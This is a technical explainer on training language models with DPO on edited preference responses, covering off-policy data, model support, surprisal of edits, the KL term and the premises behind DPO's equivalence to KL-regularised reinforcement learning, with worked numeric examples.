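# Training language models on edited responses: off-policy data, DPO's guarantees and the KL term

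## Preference training and where edited responses come from

Preference training is one of the last stages in building a chat model. People, or models standing in for them, compare answers to the same prompt, and training shifts the model towards the answers they preferred. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, is a widely used method for this. The compared answers usually come straight from a language model, but some are model answers that somebody has fixed.

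### A model as a distribution over responses

A language model produces text in small units called tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Given a prompt and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying these probabilities along a response y gives the probability of the whole response to a prompt x:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

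Here y_t is the token at position t, y_{<t} is all the tokens before it, and T is the length of the response. The function π is the model's policy, a term from reinforcement learning. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains the analogy, in which the text so far is the state and the next token is the action. When the model answers a question, it draws one sample from π. Because the formula is a product of token probabilities, a response containing a token with a probability of one in ten thousand has a probability of at most one in ten thousand, however ordinary the other tokens are.

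A preference pair is a prompt x with two responses, the preferred y_w (w for "winning") and the rejected y_l (l for "losing").

### The objective and its KL term

The older recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first fits a reward model to the pairs. This is a function r(x, y) that gives each response a score. Training then looks for the policy with the highest value of

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

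The first term is the average reward over prompts x from a collection D and responses y sampled from the policy. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy π_ref, a frozen copy of the model from the start of preference training. The positive constant β sets the strength of the penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only near the text it was trained on, and without a penalty the policy may lose its variety and settle on a single high-scoring answer.

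Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, where C is a corrected answer. The reference policy produces C 1% of the time and A or B the rest of the time.

| Response | Probability under π_ref | Probability under π | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.30 | −0.49 |
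| C | 0.01 | 0.20 | +3.00 |

The log-ratio is the natural logarithm of the trained policy's probability divided by the reference policy's. Reverse KL, the kind in the objective, averages the log-ratio over the trained policy's outputs: 0.50 × 0 + 0.30 × (−0.49) + 0.20 × 3.00 = 0.45. Forward KL inverts the ratio and averages over the reference policy's outputs: 0.50 × 0 + 0.49 × 0.49 + 0.01 × (−3.00) = 0.21. The results differ because C has a weight of 0.20 in the first sum and 0.01 in the second.

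Nobody can add up every term for real responses, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 different responses of a hundred tokens. Trainers therefore estimate reverse KL by sampling responses and averaging their log-ratios. In *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training, Lambert writes the divergence as an average over responses drawn from the trained policy, π. The samples have to come from this policy because its probabilities are the weights in the sum. The mean of the same log-ratios over samples from the reference policy would converge to −0.21, which cannot be right because a KL divergence is never negative.

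### The DPO loss

DPO does away with the reward model and with the sampling. Rafailov and colleagues turned the objective above into a loss that a trainer can compute from stored pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,h(y_w)-\beta\,h(y_l)\big)\Big],\qquad h(y)=\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

D is now the set of preference pairs, and the loss is an average over it. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and β is the same constant as before. h(y) is the log-ratio of a response, written here as a difference of two logarithms. The log-ratio multiplied by β is called the response's implicit reward, because DPO treats it as a score even though there is no reward model. The margin is the log-ratio of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, and the loss falls as the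 margin grows.

In the table, C is the preferred response, B is the rejected one, and β = 0.1. Before training, the two policies are identical, so the margin is zero and the loss is 0.693. After training, the margin is 3.49 and the loss is 0.534. C has become twenty times as likely, but the loss has dropped by less than a quarter, so further training would keep increasing the margin.

This calculation depends only on the difference between two log-ratios. It uses neither response A nor any fresh sample from π. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) points out that DPO does not explicitly require the preferred response to become more likely than it was under the reference policy. In Lambert's comparison, reinforcement learning instead takes each step on newly sampled responses and applies the KL penalty to every one of them.

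### On-policy and off-policy data

On-policy data are text sampled from the model being trained, and off-policy data are text from any other source. The survey by Zhao and colleagues counts expert demonstrations, a teacher model's output and samples saved from earlier versions of the same model as off-policy. It separately distinguishes online training, where new data keep arriving, from offline training, where the data set stays fixed.

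By this definition, even textbook DPO is on-policy only at its first step. In the procedure Rafailov and colleagues outline, both responses in a pair come from π_ref, the model at the start of training. Each update then moves the model away from the policy that produced the data. Developers can limit the gap by collecting new pairs. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training in which DPO mostly used the latest batches of preferences, gathered with the best models of the round before. This was meant to make the data fit the current policy better.

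Samples saved from last month's model are only mildly off-policy, because the current model could plausibly produce most of them. An edited response can be more off-policy, since it may be text that no version of the model would have produced.

### Who edits, and how much

For Llama 3, annotators compared responses from two different models and graded how much better the preferred one was. They could then improve the preferred response, either by rewriting it themselves or by prompting the model with feedback to refine it. Some prompts therefore had three responses, with the edited one ranked first, the chosen one second and the rejected one third, and the reward model trained on these triples. The description of the DPO stage mentions only chosen and rejected responses, so it is less clear how the edits were used there. In dialogues with tools such as a search engine, annotators edited a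 message when both candidates had major problems.

Other projects use edits as their main source of preference data. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) worked with a model that describes images and often mentions things that are not in them. Annotators corrected only the false segments. The corrected description became the preferred response and the flawed one the rejected response. The data set had only about 1,400 prompts, and the average response had 64.4 words and 2.65 corrected segments. Of the corrections, 41.2% fixed wrong objects, 20.3% wrong positions and 16.5% wrong numbers.

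Human judges then found hallucinations in 55.5% of the trained model's responses, against 74.7% for the base model. Part of that gain came from fine-tuning on a set of questions about images, which alone brought the figure down to 65.1%. Adding the corrections with ordinary DPO lowered it to 57.5%, and a variant that gives extra weight to the corrected words lowered it to 55.5%. The test had 146 items, so the differences between the variants are rough estimates.

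*HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is a larger open collection of edits by people asked to improve whole answers. One group of annotators wrote feedback on responses, and a separate group edited 14,461 of them to match the feedback. Wang and colleagues left out responses that most annotators rated perfect, because there was nothing to improve, and those rated not helpful at all, because they needed a complete rewrite. Edited answers had about the same average length as the originals except in programming, where they grew by 782 characters. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to imitate the editors, it often returned the original unchanged. They suspect this is because human edits keep most of the original tokens, so copying already scores well.

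Users also edit responses, without pay and for their own purposes. For example, someone asks a writing assistant for an email, changes the draft and sends it. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) models such a user as an unknown distribution q(y′ | x, y), the probability of ending up with text y′ given the prompt x and the draft y. It applies DPO to these pairs, with y′ as the preferred response. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues note that both responses in a pair are normally independent samples from the reference policy, whereas here the reference policy generates only y, and the user edits it into y′. A user may also stop editing as soon as the draft is good enough, so y′ can be better than y and still far from the best answer.

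Models can do the editing too. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) prompted a model with requests meant to draw out harmful answers, then had it criticise each answer against a written principle and revise it. In their example, the model first recommends an app for breaking into a neighbour's wifi, then in its revision calls this an invasion of privacy and advises against it. They fine-tuned a model to imitate the revisions, and later built each preference pair from two fresh samples of that model rather than from the revisions themselves.

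Hugging Face's *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (2024) trained a model with DPO on pairs in which the revision was the preferred response and the first answer was the rejected one. The model avoided undesirable output on all ten test prompts, compared with five for a baseline. A model trained only to imitate revisions also avoided it on all ten, so this test does not show that DPO on the edited pairs improved on imitation.

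Self-revised responses can be off-policy even though a model wrote both the first answer and the revision. The model generated the revision from a prompt that included its first answer, a critique and an instruction to rewrite. At deployment it is given only the user's prompt, and the probability of the same text given that prompt can be far lower.

The last source is a stronger model that revises a weaker one's answers. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) includes an example of an answer and its revision. The prompt contains a table of five restaurants, three of them in Paris, and asks how relevant the example "A restaurant in Paris" is to the table. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, answered, and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo revised the answer.

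| Part of the answer | Original response | Edited response |
|---|---|---|
| How specific the example is | Paris accounts for "only 2 out of 5 restaurants in the table" | Paris is "the city for 3 out of the 5 restaurants listed" |
| How frequent Paris is | 3 out of 5 | 3 out of 5, now with "60%" and the word "majority" |
| Ending | Asks the user to rate the example | Drops the question and praises Paris as a culinary capital |

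Changing a single digit would have removed the error, and the original had the right count one item further on. The reviser rewrote much more than that, and some of the changes were only decorative. This is typical of the data set. Its prompts asked for minimal revisions, yet preferred and rejected responses differ on average by 1,108 single-character changes. The two responses share 43% of the tokens that occur in either, compared with 39% for two independent samples from the small model. An "edited" response can therefore be the original with a few words replaced, as with the image descriptions, or close to a new answer that follows the old outline.

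### Two meanings of "off-policy correction"

In reinforcement learning, "off-policy correction" means a statistical adjustment for data that a different policy generated. The adjustment leaves the texts themselves unchanged, so the term does not refer to edited responses, even though they are corrections and are off-policy.

The standard tool is the importance weight, the probability of a sample under the policy of interest divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. In the three-response example, samples from the reference policy would get weights of 1 for A, 0.61 for B and 20 for C. With these weights, the average log-ratio is 0.45, the correct reverse KL, even though every sample came from the reference policy. However, the result depends heavily on C, which appears on average once in a hundred draws. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes more generally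 that importance weights remove the bias, but their high variance can make learning unstable.

Recent papers use the term in this second sense. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) and *Adaptive Layerwise Perturbation* (2026) reweight samples because the software that generates text and the software that trains on it compute slightly different probabilities for the same model. *WPO* (2024), which is closer to DPO, gives more weight to preference pairs that the current policy is more likely to produce. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that a proper correction must also divide by the probability under the policy that wrote the text, though it finds that WPO's weights consistently improve on DPO. For a response that a person edited, that divisor would be the unknown probability of the person writing exactly those words.

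In this report, an edit puts text into the data that the model did not write, while reweighting tries to correct averages computed on data from another source. Ordinary DPO does not reweight in this way. When the policy that produced the pairs is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues advise first fine-tuning a model on the preferred responses and using the result as π_ref, to reduce the mismatch between π_ref and that policy. With edits, the mismatch is typically only in the preferred response, because the model wrote the rejected response but not the preferred one. Such pairs do not meet the assumption in DPO's theory that the model's own policy produced both responses.

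## When an edited response lies outside a model's support

A model's support is the set of responses to which it gives a probability above zero. Some papers on preference training describe expert corrections as outside the support of the model being trained on them. Taken literally, this is almost never true, and the looser version of the claim needs a careful definition before anyone can measure it.

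### Exact support

At each position a language model computes one number z_i, called a logit, for every token i in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The exponential of a finite number is positive, so the model gives every token a positive probability. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is positive too. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, also conclude that the model gives a positive probability to every finite response that the generation rules allow. An edited response can therefore be extremely unlikely, such as a restaurant review with a Latin sonnet inserted, and still be inside the support.

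Sampling software can change this. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens at each position. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both methods give every other token a probability of zero and rescale the probabilities of the tokens they keep. If k is 50, the model can't produce a response in which even one token ranks 51st or lower.

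Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, sampled their original responses with top-k and top-p together, then had OpenAI's vision model GPT-4V correct them. Some of those corrections may well lie outside the sampler's exact support, meaning that the sampler could not have produced them. But the DPO loss normally takes its probabilities from the full softmax, before any truncation, so these corrections still have nonzero, though possibly low, probability under π_ref, and their log-ratios stay finite.

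### Effective support

People usually mean effective support, the responses that a policy has a realistic chance of producing in a feasible number of samples. If a single sample has some feature with probability s, the probability that at least one of n independent samples has it is 1 − (1 − s)^n. This is close to one when s is far above 1/n and close to zero when s is far below it. Wu and colleagues also calculate an upper bound on s when every sample fails. If 8,192 samples contain no success, s is below about 0.00037 with 95% confidence.

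The number of attempts matters a great deal. On one set of dice problems, the small base model that Wu and colleagues tested solved none with four attempts per problem, 48% with 1,024, and all with 8,192.

These figures count any correct solution, however the model words it. The probability of one exact string is much lower. Suppose an original response has 200 tokens and an average log probability of −0.3 nats per token (the nat is the unit for natural logarithms), which corresponds to a probability of 0.74 for each token. This value is realistic, because Wu and colleagues measured average entropies, which are expected values of minus log probability, of between 0.12 and 0.55 nats per token on mathematics problems. The whole response then has a log probability of −60, or a probability of about 10^−26. Although the model wrote this response, it will almost certainly never write the same 200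 tokens again. Effective support therefore makes sense for a kind of response, such as all answers that give the right number of restaurants, but hardly for a single long string.

Support is also a property of one policy, whereas coverage compares a policy with a data set or a second policy. For example, *The Coverage Principle* (2025) compares a target policy with a model and derives how many samples the model needs before the best of them is about as good as the target's responses. A data set can contain an edit that the model would never have written and still provide no information about most of the responses the model might give.

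Low probability does not mean low quality either. Editors are useful precisely because a model gives some good answers too rarely.

The source of a text also doesn't determine whether it lies outside a model's support. Wu and colleagues took competition problems that neither their base model nor its reinforcement-trained version had solved, and measured how well the base model predicted solutions by two stronger models. On problems from AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition, the base model's loss was 0.60 nats per token on DeepSeek-R1's solutions and 2.17 on Claude Sonnet 4's. Both sets of solutions are off-policy, since the base model wrote neither. The losses probably differ because the base model's developers had trained it on DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

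### The fixed threshold

Yang and colleagues call a response on-policy if π_ref(y | x) > ε, where ε is a small positive number. *P²-DPO* (2026) adopts this definition, and both papers use it to argue that the KL penalty keeps a model from learning responses with probabilities below ε. *SAGE* (2026) makes a similar distinction for reinforcement learning.

The definition fails for long responses because a response's probability shrinks as it gets longer. Suppose ε is one in a million, a log probability of −13.8. At an average of −0.3 per token, any response longer than 46 tokens falls below ε. The definition would then label it off-policy even if the model had just sampled it.

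A smaller ε does not help. Suppose it is 10^−30, a log probability of −69.1:

- The 200-token original passes, at −60.
- A 300-token response from the same model fails, at −90, although nobody has edited it.
- A 20-token response passes, at −62.1, even though an editor has put in five tokens that the model would write once in 100,000 times each.

So the threshold mostly sorts responses by length, and it becomes useless for models that write out long reasoning before answering. One 7-billion-parameter model in Wu and colleagues' study averaged 7,745 tokens per response and 0.37 nats per token. This gives a typical response a probability of very roughly 10^−1,200, which is too small for double-precision arithmetic to represent.

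Yang and colleagues did not apply the threshold in their own experiment. They plotted the average log probability per token for each of 200 heavily revised responses. Averaging corrects for length, but it also reduces the effect of a short edit. Five tokens with a probability of 0.00001 each lower the average of a 200-token response from −0.30 to −0.58, but they lower the average of a 2,000-token response only to −0.33.

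### Measuring the edit

A better approach is to measure surprisal where the editor made changes. A token's surprisal is its negative log probability given the prompt and the tokens before it. Two useful measures are the total surprisal of the tokens the editor added and the difference in log probability between the original and edited responses.

Suppose the editor replaces five tokens of the 200-token original with tokens that each have a probability of 0.00001. Each new token has a surprisal of 11.5 nats, for a total of 57.6. The other 195 tokens still contribute 58.5 nats, so the log probability of the response falls from −60 to about −116. The drop is 56.1 nats, slightly less than 57.6, because the five deleted tokens had a total surprisal of 1.5 nats. The edited response is about 2 × 10^24 times less likely than the original. The drop and this ratio would be the same if the response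 had another thousand unchanged tokens before the edit.

The same quantity appears in a proof in *MInTRL* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's method, a second model reviews an answer while the first is writing it, replaces a faulty step with a short correction and lets the first model continue. If each corrected token has a probability of at least ν under the first model, N corrected tokens can produce responses that are at most (1/ν)^N times less likely than those the first model could already produce in a limited number of samples. Five tokens with a probability of 0.00001 each give a factor of 10^25, whose natural logarithm is the same 57.6 nats as before. The proof has the problems that come with a fixed threshold on single responses, but this factor does not depend on the threshold or on response length.

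How improbable a correction is depends on the model. Chen and colleagues used the trained model's own log probabilities for the corrected tokens as a reference point in training, then tried replacing them with a constant. This raised the average mathematics score of a 1.7-billion-parameter model from 29.6 to 35.5, but lowered the score of a stronger model, which supplied its own corrections with a solution plan in view, from 52.3 to 48.5. They suspect that many corrections were extremely improbable under the weaker model but not under the stronger one. This is a sensible guess, although it is based on the scores and the source of the corrections also differed.

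The difference in log probability between the edited and original responses can mislead when an edit changes the length. Deleting a 40-token sentence raises the log probability by about 12 nats simply because there is less text. The surprisal of the inserted tokens is the safer measure for such edits.

### One likely word, or a new style

Two other edits of the same 200-token original show what we can and cannot determine from the numbers. In the first, the editor corrects a single digit. The model gave the wrong digit a probability of 0.6 and the right one 0.3. In the second, the editor rewrites the whole answer in a different style at the same length, and each of its tokens has a log probability of −1.

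| Response | Log probability | Surprisal of new tokens | Drop from original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −60 | none | 0 |
| Five rare tokens | −116.1 | 57.6 | 56.1 |
| One likely digit | −60.7 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| New style throughout | −200 | 200 | 140 |

The corrected digit is off-policy only in the sense that a person typed it. Given the same opening, the model would have written it in three samples out of ten. An edit can even make a response more likely under the model than the original, if the original contained a token the model was unlikely to sample.

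The rewrite is harder to judge. It has by far the lowest probability, yet no single token in it would surprise anyone, since a log probability of −1 is a probability of 0.37. Let S be the set of all responses in the new style. For any response y in S,

$$-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)=-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(S\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x,S)$$

The first term on the right is the surprise of the model using this style, and the second is the surprise of this particular wording given the style. Only the first bears on effective support. If one answer in fifty has the style, the first term is 3.9 nats and the remaining 196 come from the wording. If one answer in a billion has it, the first term is 20.7 nats, and the total is still 200. Token probabilities alone cannot distinguish the two cases, so it is necessary to sample a few thousand answers and count how many are in the style.

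### Text that follows an edit

The figures for the five rare tokens and for the digit hold only if the other tokens keep their probabilities. Tokens before the first change do. Later ones need not, because the model conditions each token on everything before it. Write y for the original, y′ for an edited version of the same length, and ℓ_t and ℓ′_t for the log probabilities of their tokens at position t. Let C be the set of changed positions and τ the first of them. Then

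$$\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)=\sum_{t\in C}(\ell_t-\ell'_t)+\sum_{t>\tau,\;t\notin C}(\ell_t-\ell'_t)$$

The second sum covers words that the editor left unchanged. If a hundred of them each become 0.1 nats more surprising, the edited response's log-probability falls by another 10 nats. The sum can also be negative. In the answer about Paris restaurants, correcting the first count to 3 probably makes the 3 in the next item easier to predict.

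In *Localizing Credit at the Divergence*, Li, Hong and Lan (2026) scored a model's failed solutions twice, once with a successful solution to the same problem in the model's context and once without. The two sets of predictions were nearly the same up to the first token where the solutions differed, diverged sharply there, and came back together over the next 10 to 15 tokens. The result suggests looking closely at the first changed token in an edited response and the short stretch after it, although the solutions in this study were not edited texts.

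A correction can change everything after it when the model itself writes the continuation. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *InT*, took 334 problems that a small model had failed in all 128 attempts. The same model compared a failed solution with a reference solution and proposed one replacement step. Continuations from the original wrong step succeeded 0.07% of the time, compared with 1.56% from the replacement. The resulting solutions had a high likelihood under the base model, so a correction can redirect what follows without being improbable.

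Researchers disagree about whether such a continuation counts as on-policy. In *MOER*, Zhong, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, using expert solutions by DeepSeek-R1. The model received the opening of an expert solution and wrote the rest. The opening was the expert's entire reasoning for the first 50 training steps, then gradually shrank to a tenth of it. Whenever the model's completion led to a wrong answer, the full expert solution replaced it.

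Zhong and colleagues tracked the average probability of three groups of tokens during training: those the model wrote without help, those it wrote after an expert opening, and those in the openings themselves. The tokens it wrote after an opening were substantially less probable than those it wrote without help. They argue that the opening puts the model in contexts it would rarely reach alone, so the model's continuation is effectively off-policy with respect to the original prompt.

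The measurement is weaker evidence than the argument. The model sampled those continuations itself, so low average probabilities mean that it was less certain at those points. An unfamiliar context would have that effect, but so would a harder part of the problem. The argument needs no measurement, because it follows from the product rule. For an opening a and a continuation b,

$$\pi(a,b\mid x)=\pi(a\mid x)\;\pi(b\mid x,a)$$

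The model sampled b from the second factor, but the first factor can be very small, which makes the probability of the whole text very small too.

Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, treat the same kind of continuation as on-policy. They add the opening to the prompt and do not train on its tokens, so only the second factor matters for their purpose, and their treatment is consistent. In a preference pair, however, the edit is part of the response, and the deployed model has to produce it on its own. Even if the words after the edit are unchanged, the model may almost never produce the text that contains them.

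Treating continuations as off-policy made little difference to Zhong and colleagues' scores, raising the average from 48.9 to 49.1 on mathematics and from 58.7 to 59.0 on general reasoning. It more clearly improved stability, because the alternative made responses grow excessively long late in training.

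## What DPO guarantees and what it assumes

A trainer can compute the DPO loss on any pair of texts, whoever wrote them, but doing so doesn't guarantee a good policy. The theoretical case for DPO is a proof that its loss has the same optimum as the KL-regularised objective. The proof needs four premises, and edited data fit some of them much less well than others.

### From the objective to the loss

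Rafailov and colleagues begin with a prompt x and a reward function r, and define a new policy:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The exponential favours responses with a high reward. Z(x), the partition function, makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

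$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

With this expression in place of r, the objective for one prompt becomes

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The policy π affects only the last term. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π* is the only optimum.

Nobody can use the formula for π* directly, since Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. DPO gets rid of Z(x) by working with comparisons. It assumes the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂ depends only on the reward difference:

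$$p(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive the model by assuming that a rater perceives each response's reward plus random noise and picks the response with the higher total. If the noise terms are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution, the sigmoid formula follows.

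Both rewards contain the term β log Z(x), so it cancels in the difference. The preference probability is then σ(βh*(y₁) − βh*(y₂)), where h* is the log-ratio under π*. DPO replaces π* with the policy being trained and fits its parameters to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. The DPO loss is the negative log-likelihood of those preferences.

The three responses from the first example can illustrate these steps. The reference probabilities are 0.50 for A, 0.49 for B and 0.01 for C. Let A and B have a reward of 0 and C a reward of 0.3, with β = 0.1. The factor for C is then e³ ≈ 20, Z is 1.19, and π* gives A 0.42, B 0.41 and C 0.17. People would prefer C to B only 57% of the time, yet the optimal policy makes C 17 times as likely as before. The log ratios of π* to the reference are 2.82 for C and −0.17 for B, and multiplying their difference by β recovers the reward gap,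 0.1 × (2.82 + 0.17) ≈ 0.30.

### The guarantee

The result holds under these premises:

1. The reference policy gives every response that matters a positive probability.
2. Preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, with finite reward gaps.
3. The comparisons determine the reward gap between any two responses to the same prompt.
4. Some setting of the model's parameters produces π*.

Given unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation, the DPO loss and the KL-regularised objective share a single optimum, π*. This theorem does not cover small data sets or the path gradient descent takes.

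The four premises do not require the model to have written the responses. Rafailov and colleagues sample both responses from π_ref in their standard procedure, but no step of the derivation uses this. The theorem therefore applies to off-policy text unless that text breaks one of the premises.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, prove that DPO matches two-stage reinforcement learning even when people's preferences do not follow the Bradley-Terry model. The reward is then the best Bradley-Terry fit to those preferences. The proof still requires that this fit have finite rewards.

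### Positive reference probability

If π_ref gave a response zero probability, so would π*, whatever the reward. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that any policy that minimises the DPO loss also gives such a response zero probability, even if the response appears in the data. They conclude that training can miss good responses outside the reference policy's support.

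The result is correct but hardly applies here, because a softmax gives every response a nonzero probability. The derivation treats even the edit with five rare tokens like any other response. A low reference probability does make the edit rarer under π*, but that trade-off is part of the objective, and DPO is still equivalent to the objective.

### Finite reward gaps

Data sets of edited responses usually label the edit as preferred in every pair, because someone changed the original to fix its shortcomings. Under Bradley-Terry, a preference probability of 1 requires an infinite reward gap, since σ(5) is 0.993, σ(10) is 0.99995 and no finite number gives 1. The DPO loss on such a pair therefore keeps falling as the margin grows and never reaches a minimum.

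Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues consider two responses that are equally likely at the start, where the first is always preferred. DPO's optimum gives the first a probability of 1 and the second 0 at every value of β. They also trained small policies over three responses, a, b and c, on the comparisons a over b, b over c and a over c. After 18,000 steps, DPO had put all the probability on a at every strength of regularisation they tried.

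Statisticians have known the general condition for finite and unique scores since 1957. If an arrow runs from response i to response j whenever i has beaten j at least once, such scores exist exactly when one can follow arrows from every response to every other, as *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) explains. In edited data, arrows run only from edits to originals, so the condition fails. Bong and Rinaldo's *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021), which Rafailov and colleagues cite for the consistency of DPO's estimates, notes that an undefeated item gets an infinite score.

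Ordinary preference data have a milder form of the problem. Most pairs get only one label, so each pair looks certain. Three raters who each favour the better response 80% of the time will all choose it in 51% of cases. Adding raters would eventually reveal the disagreement, but adding editors would not, because the procedure automatically labels the edited response as better. Disagreement would appear only if someone also checked whether the edits were improvements and sometimes decided that they were not.

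In practice β keeps some influence. The gradient of the loss on a pair contains the factor σ(−β × margin), which is below 0.01 once β × margin reaches 5. The margin at that point is 50 nats if β = 0.1 and 5 nats if β = 1. In a run long enough to get there, a larger β therefore leaves a smaller margin, even though endless training would push the margin past any limit. A real model also shares parameters between responses, so conflicting pairs can limit each other's margins.

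Rafailov and colleagues' own test had fixed winners too. A classifier scored continuations of film reviews, and the more positive one in each pair won. DPO still achieved a higher reward than PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, at every KL distance they measured. They evaluated policies every 100 training steps, so early checkpoints count in DPO's favour. Training on fixed winners can therefore still work if it stops early enough.

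Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning suffers less because a regularised reward model never fits the infinite gap. For direct training they propose Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO), which replaces DPO's loss with a squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\Big(h(y_w)-h(y_l)-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2\Big]$$

The margin now has a finite target of 1/(2β), which is 5 nats at β = 0.1 and 0.5 nats at β = 1. In the example with two equally likely responses, the winner's probability ends at 0.99 if β = 0.1, 0.62 if β = 1 and 0.51 if β = 10. So β again controls how far the policy moves, even though one response always wins.

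The proof that IPO's loss optimises its stated objective requires the two responses to be independent draws from one distribution. Edited pairs don't meet this condition, because an edit depends on its original and comes from a different source. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that IPO's optimum depends on the sampling distribution as well as on π_ref. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) adds that IPO controls only the ratio between the two responses' probabilities. Both responses could become a thousand times less likely without changing the margin. IPO therefore handles fixed winners well, but it does not by itself keep the policy near π_ref.

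### A disputed extra condition

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the equivalence also requires π* to give the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. This requirement fails when π_ref favours the rejected response by more nats than the reward gap divided by β. They report that it fails for 45.5% of pairs with Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1.

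That number mostly reflects how often the reference model gave the preferred response a lower probability. The reward term averaged 0.20 nats, while the difference between the two reference log probabilities had a standard deviation of 46.69 nats. Much of that spread may come from length. π* would rank edits with rare tokens below the original far more often. In the five-token example, the edit's reference log probability is 56 nats lower than the original's, so at β = 0.1 people would have to prefer the edit 99.6% of the time for π* to give both the same probability.

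A failure of this kind does not break the equivalence. Response C beats B in 57% of comparisons, yet π* gives C a probability of only 0.17, against 0.41 for B, because C started with a much lower probability. If the data match that 57% win rate, the DPO loss is lowest when the odds of C against B equal those under π*. Yang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the algebra holds with or without such a failure. Their argument relies on a loss that always pushes the margin up, and the expected loss does that only if the same response wins every time. With edits, the same response usually does win every time, so the divergence they describe is real, but the fixed winner causes it.

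Their remedy adds a required margin to the loss. They tested it on reference models deliberately fine-tuned on rejected responses. When a fifth of the data was used for this fine-tuning, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, was 27.6% with the remedy and 17.2% with DPO. The margin evidently helped when the reference policy was poor, whether or not the theorem is right.

### Rewards that the comparisons determine

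Comparisons don't determine the absolute level of a reward. This is harmless because, as Rafailov and colleagues prove, adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes neither the preferences nor π*. It is a bigger problem when the comparisons don't determine the differences in reward between responses.

Kim and colleagues describe exactly how much freedom they leave. Take any policy that minimises the DPO loss, and consider the responses to one prompt that appear in the data. Multiply their probabilities by a common factor, then distribute the remaining probability over all other responses in any way at all. The new policy has the same loss. If the data compare only B and C, for instance, these three policies are equally good by DPO's measure:

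| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| π* | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Nearly everything on A | 0.98 | 0.014 | 0.006 |
| Almost nothing on A | 0.001 | 0.709 | 0.290 |

The KL-regularised objective has only the first as its optimum. So π* is still a solution of DPO, but one among infinitely many.

Edited data are especially fragmented. If a project samples five answers to a prompt and an editor improves each one, the result is five separate pairs. No chain of comparisons connects one edit with another, so the data can't determine which edit is best. Yang and colleagues can extend their results from pairs to a whole policy only if such chains connect all the compared responses to a prompt. Even a fully connected set of ten responses would leave out nearly all the text a model can produce, as ordinary preference data also do.

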